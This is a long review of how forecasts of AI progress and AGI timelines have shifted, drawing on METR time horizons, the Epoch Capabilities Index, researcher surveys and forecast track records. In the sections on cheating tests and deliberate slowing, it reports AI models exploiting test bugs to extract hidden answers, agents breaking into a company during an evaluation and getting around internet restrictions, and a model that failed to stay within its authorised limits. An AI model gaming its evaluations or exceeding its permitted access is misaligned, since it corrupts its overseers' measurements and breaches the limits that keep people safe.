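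They estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency triples every year, so training a model to a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Staff and chips also roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. Writing for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) reached a similar central estimate of 1.2, with a range that extends from well below the threshold (0.4) to well above it (3.6).

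To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. With a return of 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to triple again, so those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

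The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, and the product in the condition would be about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

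The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives a return of 0.37 and raises the threshold to 42% per point. The highest gives a return of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which is below the 9% from Anthropic's survey, so the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But research effort has probably been more than tripling each year lately, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used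 for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If AI had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points, but four times as productive after all sixteen, the last six points would have added more than 15% each, enough to cross the threshold.

Even if researchers measured an acceleration, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the software until another part holds it back. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Some new algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so they would be of limited use until companies bought more chips. But the basic condition leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips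 and data, and this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Watching the pace of progress won't settle the question quickly either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1.

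As long as the loop is too weak to sustain itself, fast progress depends on companies continuing to increase their research effort. With a return of 1 and effort tripling every year, a milestone that needs software efficiency to triple five more times is five years away. If effort grew only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency slowed to match, the milestone would be nearly 14 years away, and forecasters who had relied on the faster trend would have to move their dates later.

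## The reported AI slowdown of 2024 and 2025

Between late 2024 and late 2025, many people who follow AI closely came to think that the fast trend had already ended. Few said what they expected to happen and by when.

### What people said had stopped

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model is trained to predict enormous amounts of text, had levelled off. Until then, each much larger pre-training run had produced a much better model. Sutskever wasn't predicting that AI would stop improving, as his company was looking for another way to improve it. The critic Gary Marcus went further and said that language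 models had reached diminishing returns. He also predicted that price wars would keep AI companies' revenue low.

OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks", and smaller models trained to reason step by step beat it at mathematics.

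GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and the public considered it a flop, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a review by a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The mood was still bleak in October, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. That puts working agents around 2035, so he was forecasting slow progress rather than a halt. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, but Karpathy was writing about programming and gave no new date, so his drift rate is unknown.

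There was already evidence against a general plateau. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. Developers had achieved such gains largely without bigger training runs, by using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Sutskever could therefore be right about pre-training without AI progress having halted.

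Marcus's prediction about revenue has failed so far. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and says its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year.

### METR's time horizon

Disappointment with a product is a poor measure of progress, so most of the argument now relies on two other measures. One is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

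METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on every task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs for the original study.) Finally METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success p from the logarithm of the human time t. One way to write it is

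p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon comes from setting p to 0.8, which gives t = h × (¼)^(1/b).

GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply that b is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

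A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks, and its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines about 40 benchmarks, so it covers more than software. Epoch AI can't simply average the scores, because few models take every test and strong models eventually get nearly everything right on the older ones. It assumes instead that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

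expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits all the values of C, D and a together. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Under this formula, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. Linear growth in the ECI therefore resembles exponential growth in the time horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

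### A later date in a year of faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave unusually exact numbers for his disappointment. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) compares his probabilities, before and after GPT-5, for AI that could fully automate AI research and development.

| Full automation of AI research by | Greenblatt in January 2025 | Greenblatt in August 2025 |
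|---|---|---|
| start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The passing of time explains little of this, and the rest came from news. If he had assigned a 2% probability to the months that had since passed, ruling them out would have lowered the 25% to 23.5% and the 50% to 49%. His new probabilities rise by 7.5 points a year between 2029 and 2033, and at that rate his median would be about eight months into 2033. The median had moved eight months later in a little under eight months, a drift rate of about 1.

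Yet progress had sped up. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had thought it might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He now expected it to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

His rate was too slow. It would have put the horizon at just under five hours in February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster at METR also decided that February that the predictions she had made on 14 January for all of 2026 were already much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

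### The measured record

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It later corrected an error that had inflated its estimates of recent horizons by up to a quarter. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

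The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and the exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

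Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the pace of progress on it.

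| Measure | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 7 months |
| 50% time horizon | 2024 to January 2026 | doubles every 3 months |
| 50% time horizon, longer tasks | reported November 2026 | doubles every 3.6 months |
| ECI | before April 2024 | about 8 points a year |
| ECI | April 2024 to December 2025 | about 15 points a year |
| ECI | September 2024 to September 2026 | 14 points a year |
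| OpenAI's version of the ECI | since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year |

Neither measure rose more slowly during the supposed slowdown than before it. If five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, a gain of 14 or 15 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, which agrees with METR's data. This is not independent confirmation, because the five-point rule of thumb comes from the same models.

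A statistical objection to time-horizon estimates strengthens the case for acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 (OpenAI's o1), and most of that increase was within the easier range. The next 18-fold increase, to Claude Opus 4.6, took only 14 months, though it was entirely outside that range.

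The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested, those tasks would look too short and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

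The original claim about pre-training has also weakened. With Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic made about six months' progress in three months on its own version of the ECI. Wiblin passes on a rumour that the model is about five times as large as Anthropic's previous top models. If so, a bigger model still brought a large gain, though it costs more to run. Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months.

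### Where the measurements give out

METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it ran short of them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task suite nearly saturated. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year's progress at the recent pace. Lee concluded in April that the latest acceleration might be a statistical artifact. In May METR began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The longer tasks added in November should help, but the newest horizons now come from a different set of tasks than the earlier ones.

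Models also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

The comparison with people also overstates AI's abilities. METR's professionals are new to each project, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well could sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. If a tenfold correction applied equally to every task, it would set the horizon back by 3.3 doublings, or about a year, without changing the growth rate.

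Almost all the tasks involve software, which is probably what AI does best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, such as driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there, but very different horizons.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam has the most specific evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' success rates on its researchers' real tasks between January and July, and Naam read them as roughly flat. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), doesn't support that reading. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

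Naam now argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks imply. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend.

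Both sides may be right, because the answer depends on the success rate. The rough horizons below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two published task lengths, using the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, agents improved nearly as fast on real work as on the benchmarks, but at 80% they barely improved, because they got better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of 15 minutes. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. The averages also combine very different results, from 79% success at monitoring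 training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

AI is further behind on work that needs judgment. In a test in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, Wiblin reports that models now finish with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. A real café in Stockholm managed by AI had spent $16,000 of its $18,000 after two months, and had ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them. Nobody has a common scale for tidy and messy tasks, so it isn't clear whether the gap between them is widening or closing.

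AI's effects on the economy have been small so far. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs, although employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. These results reflect how much use people get from AI, and they would look much the same if AI were improving quickly but companies were slow to reorganise around it.

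### Whether AI has sped up its own development

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. That month METR was already examining whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research, as part of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR 2026). METR staff had begun a longer study inside Anthropic in August and published the results on 5 November.

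Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises them. By October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The central estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's September finding, but the range extends well beyond it.

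METR saw no major bottleneck in the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi infers that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The baseline period may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If the whole industry had sped up 1.9 times, the ECI would be rising by about 27 points a year instead of 14. The public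 index omits unreleased models, which METR included, but OpenAI's internal pace of 16.4 points is also far below 27.

Others expect AI progress to slow because of limits on computing power. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" as growth in computing power eases. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, gives a related reason. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total triples. After a little under four years it uses all the computing power, and from then on it can only triple each year.

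A return to the older trend of one doubling every seven months would make the predicted dates considerably later. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one working year (2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the latest rate and 39 months at the older one.

### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to delay, and such delays don't show how hard the remaining problems are. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1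 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI resumed releases less than eight weeks after it announced the September pause, launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

Calls for a lasting slowdown have continued. More than 1,350 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for international work on ways to manage the speed of development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed with its aim. By early December Amodei had written a second part with five proposals for legislation, and OpenAI had agreed to let in outside evaluators in some form, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI has also suggested tracking the pace by the perplexity of newly pre-trained models, which measures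 how badly they predict text, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Publishing this figure would make the pace easier to see but wouldn't slow development.

Pauses like those of 2026 have little effect on long-range dates. If every company stopped for two weeks each quarter and made no progress during that time, arrival dates would slip by eight weeks a year, a drift rate of 0.15. An agreement to halve the rate of progress would delay them far more, moving a milestone from five years away to ten. When companies withhold models, research can continue without showing up in public measurements, so a flat stretch in the ECI after a shelved release could mean slower progress or only less disclosure.

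## Surveys, panels and company forecasts, 2016 to 2026

In the collection of predictions from 1950 to 2012, each person answered a slightly different question, so it was hard to tell whether opinions had changed or only the wording had. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked large groups of AI researchers almost exactly the same questions four times. The date by which they expect machines to outperform people at everything has moved nearer, though how far depends on which version of the question they answered.

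### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what will be feasible rather than what companies will adopt, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. It asks a smaller group when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

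| When researchers answered | Responses analysed | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey of researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered the same two conferences and originally gave 2059 as the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) revised that date to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data, and reported the 2023 survey, which was widened to six venues. AI Impacts published the latest results in September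 2026, 21 months after researchers had answered. Portfolio's Hungarian summary, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier, a drift rate of about −0.2. AI Impacts described this as a timeline eight years shorter, but six of those years had simply passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in 15 months, a drift rate of about −10, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the next 14 months it moved another five years earlier, a rate of about −4. Over the whole period the rate was −2.2, and the distance to the predicted date fell from 45 years to 18.

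Each survey had different respondents, so the shift could come from who answered, but Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinions. The known biases mostly make the date later. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues that AI Impacts uses. In 25 interviews from August and September 2025, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. If company researchers have been dropping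 out of the sample, the date expected by the whole field may have moved closer by even more than the surveys suggest.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

In the four surveys, the predicted date for machines that can do every occupation was 77, 104, 69 and 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. It should be the same or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

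Grace and colleagues call this surprising and don't know the reason. People may think of occupations as involving more physical work, or may picture companies actually replacing their staff despite the instruction not to. The occupation question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and it doesn't include the assumption that nothing disrupts science. Before answering it, respondents name a job they think will be among the last machines can do. In 2023 they most often named jobs in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which covers much of the work at which AI has since improved fastest.

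The question's wording changes the drift as well as the date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for every occupation moved 26 years later, a drift rate of more than 4. A critic could have cited this answer to argue that AI was receding, while an enthusiast could have cited the answer to the other wording to argue that it was getting one year closer each year. The predicted date for every occupation then moved 48 years earlier in 15 months.

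Small changes of opinion can produce such large swings. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve for occupations reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it rose by only about half a percentage point a year. At that slope, lowering everyone's probability by five points would delay the 50% date by ten years. The 10% date was much steadier, at 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2023 one.

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half the respondents name the years by which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, people who named years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This difference is bigger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it can't explain the shift, because AI Impacts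 gave both forms equal weight each time. Even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined estimate in 2022.

One response is to report a range of years instead of a single year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows more clearly than the single year 2047 how much the researchers disagree with each other and how inconsistent their own answers are.

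The forecast date for AGI also depends on what share of human tasks AI must be able to do to count as AGI. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected that in 25 years (2043) AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that in 50 years (2068) it would be able to do 99%.

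More recent polls aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts series because they use easier definitions. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such AI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

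None of these dates is for the Singularity. In 2022 the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast better, runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) puts its size at 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute also asks superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

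In spring 2026 the institute asked when AGI would exist, defining AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption the dates would be later, because someone who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

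Another answer from the panel seems much more bullish, but it would be unwise to rely on it much. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts on average gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. That would mean more than half of the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 falls by 2030. But a reader of the post argued that the institute had misreported the question, and a few very high answers can pull an average well above the median.

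The clearest recent case of a receding date comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In August 2025 its users expected "weakly general AI" in April 2027. By late July 2026 they expected it in August 2028. The date had moved 16 months later in 11 months, a drift rate of about 1.5, and the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25.

The rules of the question probably explain much of this. To count, a single system must:

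- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

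Companies train language models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, and nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. An AI company could build a system that easily had the required abilities without anyone showing that it met the rules. Metaculus users are therefore partly forecasting whether anyone will bother to build and test a suitable system.

The passage of time alone could also account for 11 of the 16 months, if users thought the chance was the same every month. The other five are hard to attribute to disappointing progress in AI, since AI was beating most forecasts in those months.

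### How the short-range forecasts turned out

It is too early to check forecasts for 2050, but the dates of many shorter-term forecasts have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted AI's results on several tests. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across four questions on AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

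Later forecasts also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines some of his results with the Olympiad forecasts.

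| Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Experts in 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
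| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd, a member of the institute's panel, expected faster progress than most of the other members, but he still greatly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

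He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the new one didn't last. He also underrated how quickly scores rise from a low base. On a curve like the one behind Epoch AI's index, the progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise one from 10% to 18%. A forecaster who thought in percentage points would expect the second score to reach only 12%.

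Nearly all of these questions depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so a forecaster who got that wrong would miss most of them. The scorecard is therefore closer to one test than to six or seven. The Olympiad forecasts are more independent evidence, since people made them before the trend sped up. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

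The biggest miss was in mathematics. In 2023 AI researchers thought AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing unsolved problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. By December 2024, according to Todd, their estimate had moved roughly four years later, to about 2054. Over those 14 months, their date for AI doing *every* task had moved five years earlier, to 2042. Together, the answers put AI ahead of people at every task 12 years before it could solve a famous maths problem. Different respondents answered the two questions, but that can hardly explain so large a contradiction.

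In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd says full validation could take several years. By late November thezvi had reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If either result holds up, the researchers' forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late.

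The institute's panel had come closer when it answered a similar question. LEAP (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

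### Company leaders and Anthropic's date

The heads of AI companies should be considered separately because they see unreleased models, control how much their companies spend, and gain from high expectations. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the company heads do. In Todd's comparison, company heads were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests allowing six to 18 months for something a company leader says will happen in six.

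A forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei fits this rule fairly well. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. As far as Ryan Greenblatt could tell that autumn, this hadn't happened. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, so the wait for 90% was probably at least 14 months rather than three to six. Greenblatt also thinks the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of its usefulness. In one survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, when it was probably already writing most of their code.

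Anthropic's most important forecast is for "powerful AI". In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected systems that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had been more careful in his original essay of October 2024, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still expected roughly what it had forecast in March, so the predicted date did not move over those six months.

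Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that can do virtually all AI research by itself, virtually all remote scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. He said he would count the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant that the forecast had about a 50% chance of coming true, and he put the chance at 6%.

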